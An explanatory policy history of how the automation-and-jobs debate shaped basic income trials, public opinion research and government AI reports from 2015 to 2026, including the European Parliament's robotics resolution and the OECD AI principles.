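In June 2016, 76 percent of Swiss voters rejected a national basic income, according to Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) in *Automation and the future of the welfare state*. Campaigners, who cited automation among their arguments, had forced the vote by collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment. They suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults, but the amendment left the amount and the funding to later legislation. Because it left the cost open, voters may have objected to the potential expense without having any view about automation.

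Finland's centre-right government had announced its trial a year earlier. *Basic Income (BI) Experiment in Finland* (Kangas, 2018) lists the official motives, which included the challenge that a "4th industrial revolution" posed to the welfare state. Olli Kangas, who led the planning, cited Frey and Osborne's study in support of the trial. But the government also wanted to simplify benefits and get more people into work, and these aims shaped the design.

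The planners of Finland's basic income trial had hoped for about 10,000 participants, with several payment levels and tax rates. The constitution's rules on equal treatment, a budget of €20 million and the reluctance of the tax authorities forced them to run a smaller, simpler trial. From January 2017 to December 2018, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people received €560 a month, tax-free, whether or not they looked for work or found it. Participation was mandatory, which avoided volunteer bias. Other unemployed people on the same benefits served as the comparison group.

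Finland's basic income experiment had no overall effect on employment in its first year. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). This small gain is hard to interpret because Finland tightened its rules for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, which affected the two groups differently. Kari Hämäläinen, the economist in charge of the employment study, concluded that for some unemployed people, the obstacle to finding work was neither bureaucracy nor financial incentives.

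Recipients also reported being more satisfied, less depressed and more trusting than the comparison group. But only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, and University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* points out that nobody had surveyed either group beforehand. The differences may be real, but the trial can't establish that the money caused them.

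Support for basic income in Finland also depended on how pollsters described it. In Kangas's figures from 2015, 69 percent of Social Democratic voters liked the general idea, but 26 percent supported it when pollsters specified a €500 payment and a 40 percent tax rate.

### An American trial and a presidential campaign

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, began planning an American trial in 2016. He wanted to know whether people with free money would "sit around and play video games" or "create new things", according to *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* in The Week. OpenResearch, the non-profit that took over the project, published its results in 2024, by which time Altman was running OpenAI.

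Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, which raised average household income by about 40 percent, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. In the revised results of January 2026, the $1,000 group worked one to two hours a week less than the $50 group, and their labour force participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. They also earned about $1,800 a year less, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

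Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not move into better jobs and were no more likely to start a business. They felt better in the first year, but the improvement then disappeared. These results answer Altman's question fairly clearly for this group, although "leisure" includes much besides video games. The drop in work was moderate, and Vivalt and colleagues estimated that the lost tax revenue would add little to the cost of the payments.

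Other American trials reached different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a 2026 review from the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. The 30 randomised trials with published employment results raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of them gave money to 500 or more people, so small trials weigh heavily in that average. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes that cash strengthens employment, while Riley writes in *AI Titans Work Hard to Discourage Working* that basic income programmes "kill initiative". The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than either summary because of its size, length and use of administrative records.

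Andrew Yang took the automation argument for basic income to American voters. An entrepreneur who had never held office, he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination promising every adult $1,000 a month, funded largely by a new consumption tax. He told audiences that machines had already taken factory jobs in the states that elected Donald Trump and that truck drivers would be next. He withdrew in February 2020 after poor results in the first contests, but by then millions of people had heard him argue for basic income in televised debates.

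### What the trials could not reproduce

All of these trials took place in economies with jobs. Vivalt and colleagues note that wages for low-paid Americans were rising quickly during theirs, so their participants had more reason to work than people in a jobless economy would. Journalists and politicians mostly wanted to know whether recipients stopped working. The answer matters for basic income as a reform of today's welfare system, but it is little help in judging whether basic income would suit a world without enough work, where someone who gives up a job makes room for another person.

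The Finnish trial was especially narrow in this respect, and Kangas himself listed the criticisms. Every participant was unemployed at the start, so the trial could detect people taking up work but not people leaving it. It also kept the existing taxes, which could not have paid for a national scheme.

It is harder to know what would happen in a jobless economy if everybody received the money. Rents and prices might rise, employers might cut wages, and someone would have to pay the taxes. A trial that gives outside money to a thousand scattered people doesn't test any of this, and it can't show how people would live in a town where most of their neighbours had no job either. Frey thought that many people value work for itself, and the fading gains in well-being in the American trial give a little support to the view that cash doesn't make up for losing it.

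One American result that bears on the argument from automation is that recipients saved little and used nearly all the money to buy more or work less. This fits Ford's claim that a basic income could sustain consumer spending when wages no longer do, though it doesn't show how a basic income would be funded.

### Whether fear of automation changed minds

Supporters expected people who faced automation to want a basic income. Dermont and Weisstanner tested this with a survey of 21 European countries from 2016 and 2017, scoring each person's occupation by how routine its tasks were. People in routine jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce income differences, as earlier research had found, but they were no more likely to support a basic income. Support was higher among the young and the well educated, and much higher among the unemployed, so losing a job may increase support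 even though the risk of losing one does not.

The study has two limits. The routine scores come from an American dictionary of occupations from the late 1970s, and they measure risk rather than fear. The two are surprisingly different. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) reports a correlation as low as 0.11 between American workers' forecasts for their own jobs and some economists' forecasts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

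Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested the effect of fear more directly in a 2019 paper, "No Rage Against the Machines". In three survey experiments she gave some Americans information about the threat of automation and compared their opinions with those of people who got none. In one, workers read news articles about the threat to jobs in general and to their own. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre, the information did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. It did not increase support for a larger welfare state or a basic income either, and Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that opposition to immigration and trade stayed the same.

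Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, got a different result in a survey of about 4,300 American workers. They asked each person how likely it was that machines would take their job within ten years, then showed some of them a figure for their occupation. Among people who saw a figure at least 50 points higher than their own guess, the basic income they wanted more than doubled. The figures were averages of other workers' guesses, although half of the people who saw them were told that they came from expert economists at Oxford.

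The two results may be compatible. Golin and Rauh asked how large a basic income should be, and a person can name a larger sum and still oppose the policy. Their largest effects also came from people who had received a severe shock, and a newspaper article about robots is a much milder one.

Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson (2023), in *They're Coming for You!*, surveyed 3,600 Americans in November 2019, during Yang's campaign, and found that people who expected machines to take their own job were more likely to favour basic income. This link appeared mainly among Republicans, since Democrats tended to favour the policy anyway. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people worried about new technology wanted governments to slow it down, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation.

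The arrival of chatbots did not obviously change this. In March 2024 Zhang and Anil Menon told different groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), support for basic income and retraining hardly changed, and only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. On balance, warnings about automation made basic income more familiar to politicians and journalists but did not create a large group of voters who wanted it.

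### From basic income to a share of the profits

The idea of a basic income returned in 2025 and 2026, and this time many of its best-known supporters were building AI. *The New Republic* recounted that Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, suggested a basic income could pass on the wealth from AI to people who lost their jobs. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, reports that Altman wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, and that Elon Musk wants the government to pay a "Universal High Income".

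Basic income was supposed to cover essentials, while Musk's high income would pay for comfort. His version relies even more heavily on the forecast about machines, because it assumes they will make goods so cheap and plentiful that governments can afford the payments.

Altman's version changes who owns the machines, the question economists had ended up debating a decade earlier. In 2021 he had outlined a national fund that would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' market value each year in shares, tax land at the same rate, and distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. The dividend would stay small if AI earned modest profits and replaced few workers, since few people would need it, and would grow if profits soared while wages fell. A fixed basic income would not rise with AI profits, but it would be more secure, because a stock market crash can halve a dividend in the same month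 that people lose their jobs.

Mureithi suspects that a guaranteed payment could help technology companies win acceptance of disruption while they keep the gains. Ownership would partly address that worry if the shares came with votes as well as dividends.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, long cautious about basic income, said in 2026 that the question deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested that it could cushion the disruption from AI. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, also cites a forecast by Andrea Nahles, head of the federal employment agency, that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and that a similar number could appear. That forecast is a stronger argument for helping people change jobs than for paying everyone for life.

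The public may be less keen than the executives. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, published in April 2026, reports a global survey that found people preferred jobs to a basic income. Sharing profits also raises a problem the Swiss campaigners did not face. Many of the companies that expect to profit most from AI are American, and a German government can tax what they earn in Germany but can't easily give its citizens a stake in them.

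## How governments took up the jobs question, 2015 to 2018

Officials applied Frey and Osborne's scores to their own workforces. In a 2015 speech to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, the Bank of England's chief economist estimated that up to 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones were at risk from automation. The Bank had extended Frey and Osborne's method, and its American figure was well above their 65 million. In the same year, the two researchers helped the BBC build a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which received 1.3 million views on its first day.

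Both examples come from the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study that traces the paper through official documents up to 2020. Oxford wrote it to demonstrate impact for a national assessment that helps determine how much public money each British university gets. It is a good guide to who cited the paper, but less reliable on what the citations changed. For example, it uses a 2016 report by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers as evidence that the paper influenced American laws of 2014 on preparing young people for work. The report came out two years after those laws, so its citation of the paper can't show that the paper influenced Congress.

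### The White House in 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI and a working group of federal agencies. The workshops covered law and governance, uses of AI for social good, safety and control, and near-term social and economic effects. At this stage, the office gave jobs and control about the same attention. It also asked the public for written comments.

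The office published its conclusions in October as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the fear that machines might design better machines, which would design better ones still, until people could neither understand nor control them. In the worst case, humans would die out. But the officials concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, reprinted the passage on superintelligence in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

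They wrote that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but that it should not be the main driver of policy. They gave three reasons. First, they saw a "broad chasm" between existing systems, each good at a narrow job, and General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. They wrote that private-sector experts agreed General AI was at least decades away. Second, they thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Third, they argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while also funding research on its longer-term capabilities.

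The first reason fits poorly with a survey in the same report, in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought General AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, so "decades" was literally correct. But Frey and Osborne had given "a decade or two" for the automation of jobs, which ran to about 2033. Officials treated job automation as a question for now and General AI as a question for later, although on the researchers' estimates the two might arrive within ten years of each other.

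The second reason would hold even if General AI were close. If a government can usefully do no more than build up expertise and fund research, it does not need to decide who is right about superintelligence. The argument fails if concerns about controlling AI justify a measure that present problems do not, such as a power to stop a company from training or releasing a particular system. The officials did not discuss such measures.

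They did suggest watching for three signs of progress that researchers at the workshops had named: a single system that copes with a widening range of loosely defined tasks, a merger of the separate methods then in use, and a solution to specific problems such as transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one area to another. Language models have since gone a long way towards the first and third. The officials also proposed forecasting tournaments, in which people with money at stake predict technical advances, and repeated surveys of experts.

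MIRI, one of the groups worried about controlling AI, called the result "very promising". When the officials explained why they had set superintelligence aside, they did not mention jobs. Obama also set it aside, telling Wired that later generations could watch for General AI and deal with it.

The October report recommended that the White House publish a study of AI's economic effects by the end of the year, and it did so in December. The Council of Economic Advisers had already matched Frey and Osborne's score for each occupation to the occupation's median hourly wage. On this measure, 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The December report used these results, but it put the total share of jobs threatened at 9 to 47 percent, taking the low end from the OECD study by Arntz and colleagues.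 Oxford's case study omits the 9 percent estimate.

According to the summary in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, policymakers should prepare for five effects:

- faster growth in productivity
- demand for different skills, especially advanced technical ones
- uneven effects across industries, places, and levels of pay and education
- a job market in which some jobs disappear while others appear
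- job losses for some workers in the short run, and possibly for longer, depending on policy

The White House deliberately kept its forecast broad. It said AI might have no large new effect on the economy, or might cause a shock that left many more workers in need of help. It considered specific predictions impossible on the available evidence, though it thought drivers and cashiers were likely to lose their jobs or see them change. It also admitted that it might never be able to separate the effects of AI from those of globalisation, weaker competition and workers' declining bargaining power.

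In December 2016, the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* proposed three strategies, which were to invest in AI, train Americans for the jobs of the future, and help workers through the transition while giving them enough power to share in the growth. The first strategy would speed up the disruption that the other two were meant to soften. The plan is coherent if the gains are large and the government spends some of them on the workers who lose out, but the third strategy was the one that needed new laws and money.

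The Obama administration left office a month after publishing "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" in December 2016, without enacting the policies it recommended. In March 2017 the next Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told Axios that AI would not take American jobs for another 50 to 100 years and was not on his radar. The White House's October 2016 report on AI had set aside superintelligence as too far off, and Mnuchin dismissed job losses on the same grounds, although the report had treated them as a near-term issue.

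### Britain and Germany

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee invited Osborne to give evidence for its 2016 report on robotics and AI. He restated his findings on the susceptibility of jobs to automation, then went further than the 2013 paper, telling members that even creative jobs might be at risk in the long term. The paper's 47 percent estimate depended partly on originality being a bottleneck to automation, so Osborne was already doubting an assumption that he and Frey would revise in print seven years later. He also warned that new occupations "might not be sufficiently well paid" to make up for those lost to machines, which could worsen inequality.

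The committee asked the government for a digital strategy that would help people gain new skills throughout their working lives, and for a council to lead work on robotics. It also wanted the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, to host a permanent commission on AI's effects on society and the ethical and legal problems it raises. Retraining helps workers who lack the skills for well-paid vacancies, but it does little in the case Osborne had raised, where workers already have the skills for the new jobs and find that they pay badly. The committee's advice did not address that case.

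In 2017 Theresa May's government received the Taylor Review, a study of modern working practices that dealt largely with insecure and "gig" work. Its section on automation cited Frey and Osborne. Oxford's summary describes the review as using "the paper's methodology" to shape government plans, but the details later in the summary show a more modest influence. The review named automation as an area to watch and advised preparing people for jobs that are hard to automate, including those that rely on "non-cognitive" skills. The government's Good Work Plan followed in 2018. Oxford also lists Charles Bean's review of British economic statistics as an example, but its evidence is an annex about the people he consulted.

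In Germany the labour ministry took up the question and did more with the paper than any British body. It wanted to know what the American estimate would mean for German workers, and in 2015 economists at the ZEW institute in Mannheim, where Arntz and colleagues worked, applied the estimate to them. The economists looked at what individual employees did as well as their job titles, which was the approach behind the OECD study of 2016. The ministry also explored the new jobs that automation might create.

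Andrea Nahles, then labour minister, used both studies in her 2016 white paper, *Work 4.0*, which answered questions she had raised in an earlier green paper on work in a digital society. The "4.0" refers to a supposed fourth industrial revolution. Nahles set out several long-term scenarios, and better skills were a central aim in all of them. This may mean that improving skills is a robust policy, or that the scenarios made no difference to the decision.

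### The European Parliament's robotics report

Members of the European Parliament came closest to treating job loss and loss of control as parts of one problem. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the first text, *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), which dealt mainly with liability.

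Under European law, a person hurt by a product could claim compensation from the manufacturer by proving the damage, a defect and the link between them. Delvaux thought this would not work for a robot that learned from its own experience after leaving the factory. A care robot could pick up a harmful habit in someone's home even if the company had built it without defects. She proposed strict liability, under which the victim proves only the damage and its cause, along with compulsory insurance and a fund for cases that no policy covered. She also wanted the European Commission, which drafts EU law, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", legally required to compensate for damage they caused.

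Delvaux applied similar reasoning to employment. Robots might take over "a large part of the work now done by humans", and social security systems that depended on taxing wages might run short of money. She wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social contributions by replacing people, and how much of their revenue came from robots and AI. Governments could use those figures to tax them. She also wanted all member states to seriously consider a basic income. In both areas, she argued, the law assumed that a human would be at fault or earning a taxable wage, when that role might soon belong to a machine.

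The draft also raised the possibility that within a few decades AI could surpass human intellect in a way that threatened people's ability to control it and, perhaps, "to ensure the survival of the species". In June 2016, a short CNN story covered both this warning and the idea that robots should pay taxes (CNN, 2016).

The text changed twice before Parliament adopted it. The table compares Delvaux's draft with the committee's version (European Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, 2017) and the final resolution (European Parliament, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, 2017).

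| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee, January 2017 | Full Parliament, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots taking much of human work | Warning | Warning, adding that new jobs may not make up the loss | Struck out |
| Taxing robots | Companies report robots' contribution, for tax purposes | Examine a tax on robots' work | Struck out |
| Basic income | States should seriously consider it | A public debate that includes it | Struck out |
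| AI surpassing human intellect | Within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible in the long term | Kept as the committee had it |
| Human control of machines | No separate demand | Guarantee it at all times | Kept |
| Legal status for robots | Explore it | Explore it for the long run | Kept |

The committee made most of the cuts to the text on superintelligence. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with a long-term perspective, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The committee's final version also dropped the sentence's references to control and survival, leaving only the possibility that machines might one day be more intelligent than people. MEPs added a paragraph calling it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times. It appears beside a remark about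 old people growing fond of their robots, and does not address how anyone would control a machine more intelligent than its owner.

The committee also softened the warning about jobs by adding the economists' answer that employment had risen over 200 years of technological change and had grown faster in occupations that used computers more. The committee approved this version by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

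On 15 February 2017, the day before the full Parliament voted, Delvaux asked MEPs for a reasoned discussion of a universal income and how to pay for it, and urged them not to kill that discussion before it had begun (European Parliament, 2017). MEPs rejected the passage on basic income by 328 votes to 286, with 8 abstentions, and the one on a robot tax by 302 to 288, with 22 abstentions. Basic Income News, which reported these counts, described the rejected text as a call to "seriously consider" basic income, but that wording came from the first draft. MEPs voted down the committee's milder request for a debate.

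Delvaux told EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) that a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. This was slightly overstated, since the resolution still described low-skilled jobs as more vulnerable and warned that robotics could concentrate wealth in few hands. It also asked the Commission to track which fields were gaining and losing jobs, and to study how different possible futures would affect social security. MEPs did remove the two measures that would have cost money. EurActiv, as quoted by Basic Income News, reported that most of them preferred to concentrate on liability and favoured programmes to help people move into new jobs.

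Sources give different counts for the vote on the whole resolution. The European Parliament's (2017) press release from that day gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the same figures, but may well have taken them from the release. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, in its legislative database, lists 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. On either count, the resolution passed by more than 270 votes.

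*Delvaux report adopted*, on the bioethics news site Gènéthique, gives a third figure, 313 to 285. It probably comes from a vote on a single passage. The Polish edition of the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), lists 28 roll calls on the report, so the site could easily have reported the wrong one.

The resolution did not bind the Commission, which had only to give reasons if it declined to act on the recommendations.

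### A number, a remedy and an owner

Most of these documents drew on Frey and Osborne's figures, and international bodies spread them further. The World Bank's 2016 development report estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation, though lower wages and slower adoption of technology would reduce the effect. By 2017 the World Trade Organization could list versions of Frey and Osborne's calculation for Europe, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Officials could easily have mistaken this repetition for independent confirmation. The European Parliament's resolution was an exception because it gave no estimate of jobs at risk. Its main employment figure was a forecast shortage of up to 825,000 computing professionals by 2020.

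The scores were useful because officials could break them down by occupation, wage or country and attach the results to statistics they already collected. There were no comparable figures for concerns about controlling AI. The closest thing in the October report was the survey with its date of 2040, which a ministry couldn't break down by region.

Governments that expected mild disruption and those that feared worse both favored training. It met little opposition, whereas a robot tax split the European Parliament nearly in half. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote that its wage data "demonstrate the need for a robust training and education agenda". The data only suggest that low-paid jobs are easier to automate. They don't show whether retraining works or which skills will last. The usual advice, which the European Parliament also gave, was to develop social and creative abilities. This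 advice matched the bottlenecks to automation identified in 2013, which language models have since weakened.

Departments that already dealt with work and the economy took responsibility for the jobs question. Staff from five White House offices contributed to the December report, including the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and the budget office. In Germany the labour ministry took the lead, and in Britain the subject reached government plans through a review of employment practices. These bodies had budgets, statisticians and training schemes, so they could act on a warning about jobs without setting up anything new. The Commons committee wanted a standing commission on AI, and Delvaux wanted a European agency for robotics and AI, both with a wider remit than the existing departments had.

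No government had an equivalent department for concerns about controlling AI. The October report left those concerns to researchers and recommended that people working with AI in government and business give long-term questions "appropriate consideration".

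## What later AI policy kept from the jobs debate

Most governments that published AI strategies from 2017 onwards included a chapter on skills and the future of work. These chapters may have come from the jobs debate, but the shared subject is weak evidence of that, because governments were retraining workers who had lost jobs to machines long before 2011. Better evidence would be a citation, or an office or person active in both the jobs debate and later AI policy. An idea that AI researchers or labour ministries already held by 2005 would probably have reached AI policy even without the estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

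### The chapter on skills

In April 2018 the European Commission set out three aims for AI: more investment, a legal and ethical framework, and preparation for social and economic change. A month earlier the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani had devoted one part of a report for the French government to employment. Germany's labour ministry wrote the national AI strategy of November 2018 with the research and economy ministries. The labour ministry had earlier asked what the American estimate meant for German workers and then published *Work 4.0*, so the connection between the jobs debate and AI policy is easy to trace in Germany.

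The debate's influence is harder to trace in American policy. President Trump's executive order on AI of February 2019 was light on details, as Brookings noted, but Trump used it to direct a committee of officials to make recommendations on education and the workforce. Two years earlier, his Treasury secretary had said that job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. It has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments, one of which concerns work. The current text of that recommendation, *Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transition (Principle 2.4)*, commits governments to teaching people the skills for AI and to a "fair transition"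 for workers, with training throughout working life and support for those who lose their jobs.

A short chain of citations connects the recommendation to the 2013 paper. The OECD's explanation of the recommendation cites only the OECD's own *Employment Outlook* of 2019, which repeated the estimate that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation. Nedelkoska and Quintini had based that estimate on the 70 labels from the 2013 Oxford paper. The explanation also advises developing "distinctly human" abilities such as creative thinking and interpersonal communication. Similar advice appeared in the reports of 2016 and 2017.

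The OECD would almost certainly have written something about work even without the jobs debate. It employs labour economists, it had studied technology and unemployment in the 1990s, and trade unionists were among the 50 or so experts who scoped the principles. In the United States, Congress had passed a law in 1962 to retrain workers displaced by automation. The jobs debate supplied the estimate, the list of skills to teach and probably some urgency, but policymakers were already concerned about automation and work.

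Concerns about human control of AI took longer to get explicit wording. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 had general language on safety and human oversight. Member governments did not add until 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm.

### Near term and long term

The White House's October 2016 report treated jobs as a current question and superintelligence as a later one. AI Now, a symposium held on 7 July 2016, had separated the two even more firmly. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired it, and New York University and the White House organised it together. According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, it dealt with decisions for the next five to ten years. The AI Now research institute, which grew out of the event, lists the symposium's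 themes as inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. Control was not one of them, though the government held a separate workshop on safety and control that year.

Labour did not fit this window well, because Frey and Osborne had suggested "a decade or two" and many of the losses they had in mind lay outside it. The organisers soon became more interested in how the nature of work was changing, which did fit. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) placed its labour chapter before the one on bias, but most of the chapter covered the nature of work, including how employers use software to hire and manage people, and less of it covered how many jobs would survive.

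The jobs debate supplied material for the near-term side of AI policy, but it did not create the split between near-term and long-term issues. In January 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, drew up a list of research priorities to accompany an open letter on beneficial AI. They divided the list into short-term and long-term research. The short-term half opened with AI's economic effects and cited Frey and Osborne on which jobs machines would take first. The long-term half included control of highly capable systems. All three took control concerns seriously, and they had classed jobs as a short-term issue well before the White House did.

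In 2019 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that dividing the two kinds of concern was a mistake, because government decisions about today's systems shape later options, and some technical work, such as making systems robust and easier to understand, helps with both. They counted widespread job loss among the long-term concerns. Russell and colleagues had classed it as a short-term concern in 2015, which suggests that the labels reflected something other than when a problem was expected to arise.

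In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone identified four distinctions that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine: whether a concern involves existing systems or much more capable ones, whether its effects come soon or last far into the future, how certain it is, and how extreme it would be. Fairly modest improvements in AI might cause mass unemployment over decades, though economists disagree about whether this will happen, and it would be severe without threatening human survival. Biased hiring software already exists, does its harm now, and leaves evidence that a court can examine. Calling both concerns "near-term" omits most of the information a government would need to choose between them.

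Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme is more useful than the old labels, "near-term" and "long-term", but it is harder to use. An official who has to allocate four workshops can do it with the old labels and a cutoff date.

### Defining AI by the work it can do

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the same document, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. When this safety promise takes effect therefore depends on how AI compares with humans at work.

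The timing suggests that the jobs debate influenced the Charter's wording, as does Sam Altman's role as co-chair of OpenAI while he was planning the basic income trial. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Charter has no citations to check. Older sources suggest otherwise. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford pioneer of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Frey and Osborne estimated roughly the same quantity eight years later, with more alarm. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, starting before the 47 percent estimate appeared, and defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

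In a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called "full automation of labor". The combined forecasts gave an even chance of machines reaching the first point by about 2061 and full automation by about 2138.

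An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines do every task better, it is hard to see what could keep an occupation out of reach for another 77 years. The way the questions were asked probably explains the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise encourages people to imagine obstacles. A much larger survey in 2023 also found a gap, with dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Setting policy by such forecasts is risky, because defining automation in terms of jobs can push the date back by about 70 years without any disagreement about the technology.

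Given Nilsson's test, Grace and colleagues could easily have thought of the second question without the jobs debate, though the debate may have made it seem worth asking. The evidence doesn't settle this. AI researchers seem to have already had the work-based definition as a whole.

They also had other definitions to choose from. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no mention of work. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which he co-wrote, defines thresholds such as "minimal AGI" by how each would change the economy. The thresholds combine competence at individual skills, such as coding, with coordination, the ability of many AI agents to work together, which most benchmarks do not measure.

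Alex Imas, who directs Google DeepMind's work on the economics of AGI, expects the more visible changes to come from coordination. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms stop growing when organising work inside the company costs more than buying it outside. AI agents that lower the cost of coordination could remove that limit. Imas also expects the effects to appear in wages before employment, which is close to the view Autor and other economists had reached by 2014. In this case, the jobs debate's questions carried over through economics, because an AI company hired economists who study them.

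### Remedies old and new

In 2016 the White House proposed to train workers, strengthen unemployment insurance and raise workers' bargaining power. All three ideas have returned. In May 2026 Third Way, a centrist American think tank, proposed clearer training routes into growing sectors and a large upgrade of unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that officials designed the system for temporary job loss and for recessions. A bookkeeper whose occupation is shrinking needs a different kind of help, because the old job may not return.

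Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. In early 2016 Obama proposed a version that would replace half of the lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 would have received $4,000 in each of those years. Shortly before, the economist Robert Litan had argued in *Wage insurance*, published by Brookings, that both parties could support the policy. Brookings said it would help keep people in the labour force. In 2026 Litan published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also includes wage insurance.

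The most practical remedies on offer in 2026 have precedents in trade policy. In 2001, a decade before the automation debate began, Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers, whatever had cost them their jobs. The next year Congress created a limited version for some workers aged fifty or over who had lost jobs to imports, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme dating from 1962. Equitable Growth (2026) treats Trade Adjustment Assistance as the main precedent for helping people displaced by AI, and warns that weak responses to earlier disruption fed right-wing populism.

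The robot tax more plausibly came from the jobs debate. Bill Gates suggested it in February 2017 as a way to slow automation and pay for retraining, the same week the European Parliament voted it down. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives it a formal defence that recalls Ford's worry about firms running short of customers. In an invented example of the mechanism, ten firms sell to the same workers, and each can save $15,000 by replacing one worker with software. Each displaced worker then spends $40,000 less, spread evenly across the ten firms, and for simplicity those sales are all profit. A firm that automates alone loses only $4,000 in sales, so it gains $11,000 while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. If all ten automate, each saves $15,000 but loses $40,000 in sales.

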